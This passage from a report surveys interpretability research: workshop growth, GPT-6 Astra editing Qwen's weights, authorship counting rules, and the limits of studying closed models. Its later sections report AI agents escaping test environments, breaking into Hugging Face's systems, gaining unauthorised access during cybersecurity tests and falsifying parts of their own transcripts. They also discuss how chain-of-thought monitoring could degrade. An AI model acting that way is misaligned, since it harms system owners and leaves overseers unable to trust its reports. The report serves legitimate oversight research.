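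AI has probably helped capable people finish more research and helped others submit papers they don't understand. Pangram can't distinguish between the two, and the chairs didn't estimate how much each contributed to the growth. But the rejections and confusing abstracts make it very likely that the rise from 143 to 801 overstates the growth of sound research. Acceptances would be a better measure if the standard and format had stayed the same. The workshop accepted 93 papers in 2024. In 2026 it had room for only about 200 posters and introduced a virtual tier for other papers that met its standard.

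The chairs also did not report the authors' affiliations, so their analysis can't show whether the outside share of submissions has changed. More single-author papers might suggest more independent researchers, but a lone author can work for a company. If people without an institution submitted many of the incoherent papers, the outside share of submissions could rise even if the outside share of useful research did not.

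### Editing a model's weights with GPT-6 Astra

AI can also help university researchers do serious work. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026), four researchers at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a closed OpenAI model, could understand and change other networks by working on their weights. They did not let Astra train the networks in the usual way.

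Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the conditions varied a good deal between experiments. The table draws on his comparison and on Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026).

| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network was trained to play | 17,000 | The weights, as text | 4 of 4 correct |
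| Repair a network that failed to drive a car over an obstacle | 172,000 | The weights and one recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Find the attention heads that copy earlier text | 7.2 million | Python | All found in three models, with no false positives |
| Pick out the Gemma 3 model trained to be sycophantic | 270 million | Python | Failed in all 4 attempts |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Python and selected texts | 3 of 3 correct |
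| Improve Qwen3.5 at mathematics | 800 million | Python and 50 batched runs of the model | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma 3 at mathematics | 270 million | Python and 50 batched runs of the model | Score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7% |

The Qwen result attracted the most attention. Qwen3.5-0.8B often gets stuck repeating the same few lines, as its documentation mentions. On the MATH-500 benchmark, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one example of productive reasoning and one of reasoning that looped. Astra then took the difference between the model's mean activations on the two kinds of text and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction u that represented looping.

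Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit that followed. When neuron j in an MLP is active, its column of output weights, wⱼ, pushes the model towards looping in proportion to u · wⱼ. Astra replaced the column with

wⱼ − α(u · wⱼ)u.

If α is 1, the column no longer pushes in that direction. If α is 6, a push of +1 becomes a push of −5. Astra edited every column in layers 15 and 19 and tested the results on practice problems. Accuracy rose from about 9% to 33% with α = 1, and to 48% with α = 3. An edit along a random direction gave only 12.5%, so the choice of direction mattered. The final edit used α = 6 on 64 columns in each layer and reached 55%. Each column has 1,024 weights, so Astra changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

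The edit raised accuracy by reducing looping, without adding mathematical ability. Afterwards, 67% of the model's answers to MATH-500 ended before the limit, up from 7%, and the gain in accuracy came from those additional finished answers. Its score on an instruction-following test also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%, as expected if looping had been spoiling those answers too. The method did little for Gemma 3 because that model rarely loops.

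Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the successful attempt to find this small edit took 158 conversational turns and 80 Python runs over 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service outage to end.

### What the critics dispute

These critics dispute what Astra's success means, but none denies that the edited model scores higher. Takehi and colleagues released their complete logs and the exact changes to the weights, and an engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the model and repeated its evaluation.

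Honnibal objects that the study's summary presents two different abilities as one. Astra read weights without tools only in networks of up to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it wrote Python programs, as a human engineer would. Goedecke (2026) adds in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that even the small networks were easier to read than they sound. Their inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and he could make a revealing map of their weights with three lines of code. He thinks a competent researcher would have repaired Qwen in the same way.

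Barry tested part of that argument by replacing Astra's search for the right columns and strengths with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. He looked for the smallest total change that would push looping text away from u while barely affecting productive text. In his tests, Astra's edit scored 50.9% on MATH-500, and his own scored 51.7% while changing an eighth as many weights. When he also replaced Astra's direction with one from a simple repetition detector, the score was 47.8%. Each solution took about a minute, compared with about eight hours for that part of Astra's search. But he replaced only part of the investigation, since he kept Astra's choice of layers and already knew that an edit of this kind would work.

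Maier's main concern is the lack of repetition. Takehi and colleagues ran Astra once for each budget of model runs, and more runs did not always help. With 25 runs, the edited model scored only 14.1% on MATH-500, and it followed instructions less well than the version Astra produced with 10 runs. The team also did not compare the edit with ways to stop loops that take fewer resources, such as changing how the model selects its next word. The study is good evidence that Astra can carry out a useful interpretability project, but weak evidence of how reliably it can do so or whether it was the best tool.

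All four authors work at a university, so the paper counts as outside research under any counting rule, and Qwen's open weights made it possible. But its main instrument, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is a closed model. If OpenAI withdraws it, other researchers will still be able to check the edited weights but not repeat the search that produced them.

Open models can already do some of the simpler tasks. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave Qwen3.8-27B the weights of three of the game-playing networks. It correctly identified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each. He did not test whether it could repair Qwen3.5, a job that took Astra hours of planning and experiments.

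## Who writes the papers: affiliations, citations and counting rules

The chairs of the interpretability workshop did not report affiliations for its 801 submissions. Other researchers have counted papers on AI safety and language processing by affiliation, but their results depend heavily on how they credit papers co-written by company and university researchers. None of them tracks the share of interpretability research done outside companies from year to year. Some of their figures set limits on that share, and others measure influence and dependence, which a count of authors misses.

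### One paper under three counting rules

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* has 27 authors. Nineteen work only at universities, research institutes or nonprofits, five at the start-up Martian, and one at the start-up Adaption Labs. The other two list two employers each. Fazl Barez, the first author, is at Oxford and Martian, and Belinda Li is at MIT and Anthropic. The table shows how much credit each group gets for the survey under the three usual counting rules.

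| Counting rule | Anthropic | Start-ups | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any author: full credit to every group with an author on the paper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lead: all the credit to the first author's main institution | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fractional: equal credit for each author | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

In the fractional row, each author counts as 1/27, and the shares for Barez and Li are each divided equally between two employers. The start-ups therefore get (5 + 1 + ½) / 27 ≈ 0.24, and Anthropic gets ½ / 27 ≈ 0.02. The lead row treats Oxford as Barez's main institution because he lists it first and gives an Oxford address.

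Under the any-author rule, the credits for this paper add up to 3. CSET counts the same way, and finds an academic author on nearly 90% of papers and a company author on about half. Some researchers avoid this overlap by classifying any paper with a company author as an industry paper. That would make the survey an industry paper, although outsiders account for about three quarters of its authorship.

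No rule suits every purpose. The any-author rule shows how much of the research involves companies, and the lead rule comes closest to showing whose project each paper was. Fractional counting describes the division of labour only if all the authors did equal work. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues' paper testing SAEs has first authors at MIT and two co-authors at Google DeepMind. The lead rule credits the paper to MIT, and the any-author rule credits MIT and Google DeepMind equally. Neither rule shows that students carried out the project with guidance from a company researcher.

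*Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* found that most joint papers at two leading AI conferences had an academic first author. Switching from the any-author rule to the lead rule therefore moves most joint papers from companies to universities.

### How company output can grow while its share falls

Suppose a small field triples in three years, mostly because academics publish more, both alone and with company researchers. All the numbers in this table are invented.

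| | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with company authors only | 30 | 45 |
| Joint papers with an academic first author | 10 | 90 |
| Papers with outside authors only | 60 | 165 |
| All papers | 100 | 300 |
| Company share, any author | 40% | 45% |
| Company share, lead author | 30% | 15% |
| Company share, fractional | 32.5% | 22.5% |

The last row is based on the assumption that a quarter of each joint paper's authors work for companies. By that count, companies produced 30 + 10 × ¼ = 32.5 papers in year 1 and 45 + 90 × ¼ = 67.5 in year 4. Their output more than doubled, but their share fell by ten percentage points because everyone else's output grew faster.

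The company share of the same papers rose under the any-author rule. This can happen whenever joint work becomes more common or author lists get longer, as they have in AI generally. A claim that the outside share of a field is rising is therefore incomplete without a counting rule, and it is most convincing if it holds under all three rules.

The outside share can also rise simply because companies publish less. If outsiders publish 60 papers a year and companies go from 40 to 20, the outside share rises from 60% to 75%, even if the companies are doing as much research as before.

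### Safety papers at three conferences

The largest relevant count comes from a public tracker of AI safety research released in July 2026. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 until the tracker's release. Its developers used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract, which identified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety research.

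| Year | Classed as safety | All accepted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Interpretability is the largest of the tracker's 17 subfields, with 657 papers, and overtook research on adversarial robustness in 2023. The count misses some interpretability papers at these conferences because the tracker has a separate class for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI. A study of how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects could be put in that class, or not counted as safety research at all. Some of the growth in safety papers may also come from authors who now describe familiar kinds of work as safety research, since the language model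 classified papers using only their titles and abstracts.

The developers then searched the full texts for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. When the developers credited each paper only to the organisation that led it, Google DeepMind's total fell by about 60%, to 42, because company researchers often co-author or mentor projects that others lead. That put it third, behind the training programme MATS with 48 and Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, with 46.

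The lead ranking favours outsiders somewhat. Its developers were deliberately lax in crediting noncommercial organisations, so Mila got credit for some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. A training programme could count as the lead even if it appeared only in the acknowledgements. MATS fellows also work with company mentors, as with Kantamneni and colleagues, so a MATS paper is not always independent of companies.

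In its Winter 2025 round, which had about 80 fellows and 40 mentors, MATS deliberately reduced interpretability's share of its research in favour of evaluations and of oversight and control. A fall in interpretability papers from MATS would therefore not mean that companies had crowded out its fellows.

### A falling share for known safety organisations

In the tracker, a smaller share of safety papers had a link to a tracked organisation or funder in 2026 than in the other years combined. In 2026, 150 of 954 papers had such a link, or 16%, not counting 45 papers that the developers could not retrieve. About 600 of some 2,300 papers from all years had one, so leaving out 2026 gives roughly 450 of 1,330, or about a third. In 2019 the figure was 5 of 9, but nine papers are too few to say much about that year.

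The list includes both industry and academic organisations, so this is not a shift from industry to academia. Among them are Google DeepMind, Mila, MATS and Open Philanthropy, a funder that 120 papers credit. A professor with an Open Philanthropy grant counts as linked, but an engineer at a company that isn't on the list does not. The developers conclude that most of the growth in safety papers comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations, which seems right. Many of these newcomers are probably academics, since academics write most machine learning papers, but the tracker doesn't give their number.

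### A limit on the frontier developers' share

The tracker's published results show subfields by year, and organisations for all safety papers combined. A direct test would need interpretability papers broken down by year and affiliation, which the tracker has not published.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had authors on at most 107 + 74 + 51 = 232 safety papers, and on fewer if some papers had authors from two of them. Even if all of these were about interpretability, 425 of the 657 interpretability papers (65%) would have no author from the three companies. The developers estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, and correcting for this lowers this rough minimum to about 61%.

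The true figure is probably much higher, because these companies also publish on other safety topics. If interpretability makes up 28% of their safety papers, the same share as in the tracker overall, they had authors on about 65 interpretability papers, or 10%. So most of the interpretability papers that the tracker classes as safety research had no author from these three companies, even under the counting rule that favours companies most. Some of those papers will have had authors from Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba or a start-up, however, so the share with no company author at all is lower.

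An earlier count suggests that frontier developers did not neglect interpretability in favour of other safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development from the same three companies, published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked there. Nineteen (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability, second only to the 31 on improving human feedback.

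If that proportion is right, it says something about the companies' share of interpretability:

(company share of interpretability) / (company share of all safety papers) = 24% / 28% ≈ 0.85.

The companies' share of interpretability would then be only slightly smaller than their share of safety research overall. This estimate is rough because the two counts cover different years and kinds of publication, the tracker's category is not limited to mechanistic work, and with only 80 papers the 24% could easily be 15% or 33%. The estimate gives little support to the idea that companies leave interpretability to others, although Delaney and colleagues thought the topic might especially suit academics, because researchers can improve its methods without using the largest models.

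### Fewer papers, more citations

A large share of papers doesn't guarantee a large share of influence. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and counted them fractionally, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

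| Institutions | Citations | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, including the rest of Google | 69,453 | 969 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 17,709 | 64 | 278 |
| Meta | 12,584 | 64 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 11,973 | 369 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 8,127 | 62 | 131 |
| All five companies | 119,845 | 1,527 | 78 |
| All six universities | 78,858 | 3,578 | 22 |

The companies published less than half as many papers as the universities but received about 50% more citations. Google accounts for most of that lead. The other four companies together have about 50,400 citations, well below the universities' total. But every company has more citations per paper than the universities' average. When Strauss and colleagues allowed for the possibility that companies work on more popular topics, the odds that a paper was among the most-cited 1% were still about 4.5 times as high for company papers.

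Citations are a loose measure of influence on research. Thousands of people may cite the paper that introduced a model just because they used the model, and a company that releases popular models will collect many such citations.

Among these eleven institutions, at least, the universities' lead in papers was also smaller in safety research than in generative AI research as a whole. Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. Counted fractionally, companies had 255 of these and universities 438, so the companies' share was 37%, compared with 30% of all the generative AI papers.

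Interpretability might differ from the rest of safety research. Strauss and colleagues made it one of their eight categories, but they show its papers and citations only in charts and base none of their main findings on it. The category is also broad, covering transparency and any method of explaining a model's behaviour. A language model put each paper in a single category, so a study that used interpretability to improve alignment could count only once.

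### What the choice of institutions leaves out

The eleven institutions suit a comparison between leading companies and elite American universities, but they are a poor basis for estimating the share of interpretability research done outside the companies. The list omits EleutherAI, which built Pythia, Northeastern, which runs NDIF, and Fudan, which trained Llama Scope. It also excludes independent researchers. Open weights would encourage more universities and individuals to take up interpretability. If outside research grew in this way, Strauss and colleagues would miss most of the growth.

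Their rule for authors with two jobs also favours the listed institutions. It assigns each author to one institution, a listed one if possible. Someone with posts at Tel Aviv University and Google, as Mor Geva had in 2024, would count entirely for Google. Belinda Li's two employers, MIT and Anthropic, are both on the list, and the published rule doesn't determine which gets the credit.

Blog posts complicate the comparison further. Strauss and colleagues took both papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, because their main source, the database OpenAlex, had no Anthropic papers. They did not do the same for Google DeepMind or Meta. Their method would miss work such as Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs, published as a post in March 2025, and the forum posts in which many independent researchers report their findings.

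Other omissions understate the companies' influence. The data lack the citations for OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including those citations would raise OpenAI's total by almost three quarters. The companies' citation lead among these institutions is therefore probably larger than it looks, while their share of papers in the whole field is smaller.

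The data also end too early to test a recent trend, stopping in the month when Anthropic published its circuit-tracing method and before most of the workshop's growth. The peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), uses the same 9,439 papers.

### Papers that databases miss

Interpretability researchers publish so much outside journals that the usual databases cover little of the field. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop alone accepted 93 papers in 2024. If the share of papers from universities and independent researchers were calculated from those 23 publications, it would reflect only who writes for journals and indexed conferences.

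Following citations finds more papers but misses others. The LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that started with about 350 papers. Its author collected roughly 8,000 more that cited at least three of these and had Claude keep those that were clearly about AI safety. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers.

The author acknowledges that this method underrepresents blog posts and anything without an arXiv version. It also missed two papers from Transformer Circuits, the website where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research. A former member of the company's interpretability team commented that the arXiv versions of such papers have almost no citations and that the web pages contain many extra results. Counting arXiv citations could therefore make some of Anthropic's most influential work look insignificant.

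Leaving out company websites removes work by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and leaving out forums removes work by independent researchers. Together, these gaps could raise or lower the outside share, and the effect could change over time if one group moves towards conferences sooner than the other.

### Dependence that authorship doesn't show

Jørgensen and Hansen both work at a university, so their paper on steering with SAEs counts entirely as outside research under all three rules. But they used Google's Gemma model and SAEs, so they could not have done the same experiment without the company.

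In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of dependence in natural language processing (NLP). They randomly sampled 100 of the 829 papers at EMNLP 2022, a leading NLP conference, and recorded the earlier work that each one relied on most, including pretrained models, datasets and the best previous results. If a paper used a model built from an older model's weights, they recorded the older model as well, and continued back to one trained from scratch.

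Of the 100 papers, 87 used a pretrained model, and companies had produced or helped produce nearly all of these models. Academic papers and papers with an industry author used pretrained models at the same rate, 86%. Among the cited works from 2022, most of the models, most of the datasets and most of the best previous results came from industry.

Aitken and colleagues conclude that industry's share of important citations was more than three times what one would expect, given that 13.3% of all NLP papers from 2022 had an industry author. This exaggerates the difference, because the 13.3% comes from an analysis that looked only for the 100 largest technology companies, whereas Aitken and colleagues counted any for-profit organisation. By their definition, 44% of the papers in their sample had an industry author. Industry's share of the important citations was higher than that, but less than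 three times as high. They also caution that reliance on company models does not prove that companies have captured the field, because nobody knows which questions researchers would have asked without those models.

The same sample contains a rare count of interpretability papers by affiliation. Seventeen of the 100 papers examined an existing model or method to learn more about it. Eleven of these had only academic authors, one had a nonprofit author but none from industry, and five had an industry author. Industry authors therefore appeared on 29% of the interpretability and analysis papers, compared with 44% of the whole sample. Aitken and colleagues suggest that academics favour such work because it needs less computing power. The difference is consistent with a counter-trend, but if interpretability papers were no different from the rest, five or fewer would have an industry author by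 chance about one time in seven.

Affiliations also don't show who has received industry funding. For *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues searched online for the CVs of 681 authors from ACL 2022, another leading NLP conference. Among professors with enough information available, 66% had received industry funding (72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe). Among students, 74% had held an industry scholarship or internship.

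Most of these people would count as outside researchers in a study of affiliations. Abdalla and colleagues found in the same paper that the share of NLP papers with an author from a large technology company rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022, which is much lower than the share of professors with industry money. The two figures measure different things, since a grant from years ago may have no bearing on a professor's current paper. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* cites a similar result, that 59% of papers in top journals on AI's ethical and social implications had an author with financial ties to Big Tech.

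Nobody has published comparable figures for interpretability. The field probably depends on company models at least as much as NLP generally does, given how many researchers now use Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Some projects can use Pythia or OLMo instead, but if outside researchers wrote a larger share of the papers, most of that additional work would still be on models that companies built.

### Whether the outside share is rising

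The evidence indicates that researchers outside the frontier developers publish much more interpretability research than they did a few years ago, and that those developers have authors on only a minority of interpretability papers at the main conferences. The evidence on influence covers only generative AI and safety research as a whole, where the leading companies receive far more citations per paper than the leading universities.

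The evidence does not show that the share of interpretability papers from outside industry is rising. Showing a rise would take counts from at least two different years, and the only dated figure that separates outside from industry papers is the 12 of 17 from EMNLP 2022. The shrinking role of known safety organisations is compatible with a rising outside share, but also with a stable one if other companies have entered the field as quickly as universities have. No data supports the stronger claim that the outside share is rising faster in interpretability than in machine learning generally.

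Someone could produce the missing figures without much expense, because the tracker's developers have released their data and code. They would need to record the affiliations on 657 papers, apply all three rules, and do the same for a random sample of other accepted papers from each year. Start-ups would need their own category. The series would be short, because about nine tenths of the tracker's safety papers date from 2024 or later.

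It might also be too small to settle the matter. With 200 interpretability papers in each of two years and an outside share of around 70%, the uncertainty in the change between them is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.09,

or nine percentage points. A rise from 70% to 80% would stand out from chance variation, but one from 70% to 75% would not. In AI as a whole, the industry share in Maganur and Kejriwal's data moved by no more than three points between 2021 and 2025.

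## Research that stays inside companies: interpretability of closed models

Outside researchers can't study the internals of the models that matter most, even if they write most of the field's papers. Claude and GPT are closed, so only their developers, and the few people those developers give access to, can see the activations behind an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported serious misbehaviour by their own models in 2026, and researchers can't explain those particular failures by studying Llama or Qwen.

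### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has changed its priorities over the past year. For most of its history, the team tried to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind announced a similar change a year earlier.

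One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines one obstacle. In circuit tracing, how much one feature contributes to a later one depends partly on the dot product of their directions, which researchers call a virtual weight. Virtual weights are the same for every prompt, so a list of all the large ones ought to describe the model's computation in general, much as source code describes a program.

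But a model has far more features than dimensions, so some directions overlap by accident. Suppose the directions were random, each of length 1, in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A typical virtual weight would be about 1/√4,000 ≈ 0.016 in size, but the largest of a million would be about 0.08 by chance. A feature for Korean poetry could then seem to drive a feature for tax law, although the two are never active together. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. They suspected such accidents but had no further evidence, so Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model in which they could measure each weight's effect on the output.

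Anthropic also has a more urgent reason for the change. Developers now monitor their models largely by reading what the models write, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, developers will have to examine the activations to monitor it.

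Anthropic has had more success translating a model's activations into text than explaining its mechanisms completely. It uses these translation tools as the basis for monitors that run while customers use Claude, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Natural language autoencoders, the best-known of these tools, sometimes produce false descriptions of what a model is thinking.

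Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because serious misbehaviour is rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose misbehaviour occurs in one conversation in 100,000, and a monitor catches 90% of cases but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In 10 million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Outside researchers can test a monitor on an open model, but they can't measure its error rates on Claude without both Claude's activations and real customers' conversations.

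### Investigating real incidents

Anthropic's team also spends much of its time investigating misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. In a separate test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic blames its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

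Motivated reasoning is hard to establish from a transcript. If a model wrote that its target was only a simulation, a reader can't tell from the transcript whether the model believed this, or whether it had also registered contrary evidence and left it out.

Outsiders who can prompt the model could learn something by rerunning a test with details changed. For example, they might tell the model that its target belongs to a real, unrelated person. If the model attacked just as often, a belief that the target was fictional could not fully explain the attacks. But they would need the model's activations to find out whether it considered the harm when it acted.

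In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they had the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all in small ways, and it could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. It could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one.

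More access might not have helped much. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's view that most existing interpretability techniques work poorly on large models that act over long periods in complex settings, as this one did. So the incident is good evidence that outsiders lacked access to the model, but it gives little reason to think that access would have let them explain what happened.

Outsiders sometimes depend on the company even to learn that something went wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared when a small number of staff used a model trained for long tasks. The company's pre-deployment tests had missed them. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests based on what it had learned.

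### A refusal mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An Anthropic experiment on a simpler behaviour shows more concretely what access to a closed model's internals can add. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

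Random guessing would score about 50%, so the drop could mean that the model was unable to find the right answer rather than that it deliberately chose the wrong one. The researchers looked for the cause in the attention heads that normally pick out the correct answer.

An attention head decides how much to draw on an earlier word by multiplying two lists of numbers, a "query" from the current word and a "key" from the earlier one. If the query contains a refusal feature of strength r, and the key contains a harm feature of strength h, the attention score includes the term

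a × r × h,

where a is a fixed number that depends on the head. In Claude 3.5 Haiku this term was negative for the heads in question. When the harmful sentence activated both features, the heads paid less attention to the correct answer. If either feature is absent, the term is zero and has no effect.

Goel and colleagues tested this account by pushing a single refusal feature in the negative direction. Accuracy rose to 93%, which recovered

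(93 − 48.1) / (100 − 48.1) ≈ 87%

of what the model had lost. That is strong evidence that the feature can control the behaviour, though the researchers ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

An outside group could repeat the method on Gemma, an open-weight model, using Google's published dictionaries. But the result would explain only how Gemma responds to such questions. Finding out whether the newest Claude still withholds answers in the same way would require access to that model.

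### What outsiders can do on open models

The table compares a few research tasks on the two kinds of model.

| Task | On an open model | On Claude or GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a new method works | Anyone with enough computing power | The developer |
| Find what drives a behaviour on given prompts | Anyone, if the model shows the behaviour | The developer |
| Trace a fault to particular training examples | Anyone, if the training data is public | The developer |
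| Check internals during real use | Anyone who runs the model for real users | The developer |
| Investigate a model before its release | The developer | The developer, or assessors it admits |

Fully open models allow outsiders to do some things that users of Llama cannot. Ai2 reports that the start-up Goodfire used Ai2's open data and code to study preference training, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains in ability. Anthropic wants to answer similar questions about Claude, but Goodfire could study them on an open model without Anthropic's permission.

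Outsiders also don't have to wait long for a comparably capable model. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, DeepSeek itself estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Many university groups lack the hardware to study such large models, but someone outside the frontier developers can usually use a method that needs a model as capable as last winter's Claude.

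The delay matters more when researchers want to explain a specific incident. An open model that catches up six months later was trained differently, so it may not misbehave in the same way, or may do so for a different reason.

### Whether findings carry over

Outsiders could learn a good deal about closed models like Claude from open ones like Qwen if most models worked alike. Some results carry over. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B both seem to identify Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin. But Neuronpedia could not reproduce Claude's planning of rhymes in a small Qwen model, and one study found signs of evaluation awareness in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models.

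Two studies from November 2026 reached similar conclusions about neurons in different model families. Researchers had largely given up on single neurons because each seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) re-examined them at Goodfire using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Curt Tigges, who now works at Goodfire, previously led the circuit study on Pythia.

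The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons' contribution comes from the few that are strongly active. The researchers then traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Another language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a neuron. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted word by word from the description. The predicted values repaired 73%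 of the repairable damage.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, worked on the same problem through the Anthropic Fellows programme. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, two contexts that otherwise seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

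The agreement is encouraging, since Llama and Qwen come from different companies and the two models differ in size and design. But the studies used different measurements. A neuron that adds "John" in one text and "tornado" in another would have two functions by Goodfire's method, but it wouldn't count towards Shone and Dunlap's 1% because it never adds both at once. Neither study lists a comparison with a closed model among its main findings, so whether Claude's or GPT's neurons are equally readable remains untested in this work.

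In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used these neurons to detect harmful text and steer behaviour in open-weight models. The neurons steered about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Earlier tests found much the same weakness in sparse autoencoders.

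Researchers have applied one tool to both an open model, Gemma 3, and a closed one, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in Haiku and released their code, with a demonstration that covers heads from Gemma 3 and a selection from Haiku. They found that the heads Haiku uses to choose multiple-choice answers apply the same mechanism to a much wider range of text. They warn that what a head does on a narrow task rarely matches what it does on text in general. A result from one set of prompts may therefore not hold for other prompts in the same model, let alone in a different model.

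Methods have spread outside companies more reliably than findings. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that Anthropic's October version of the Jacobian lens came with code and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. Outsiders can test how well such a method works on Qwen, but only Anthropic can test it on Claude, so readers have to trust the company's account of the result.

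Results on closed models influence what other researchers work on. Google DeepMind's researchers changed direction partly because of an experiment they could not repeat, Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda gave this study as his first example when he explained the change.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

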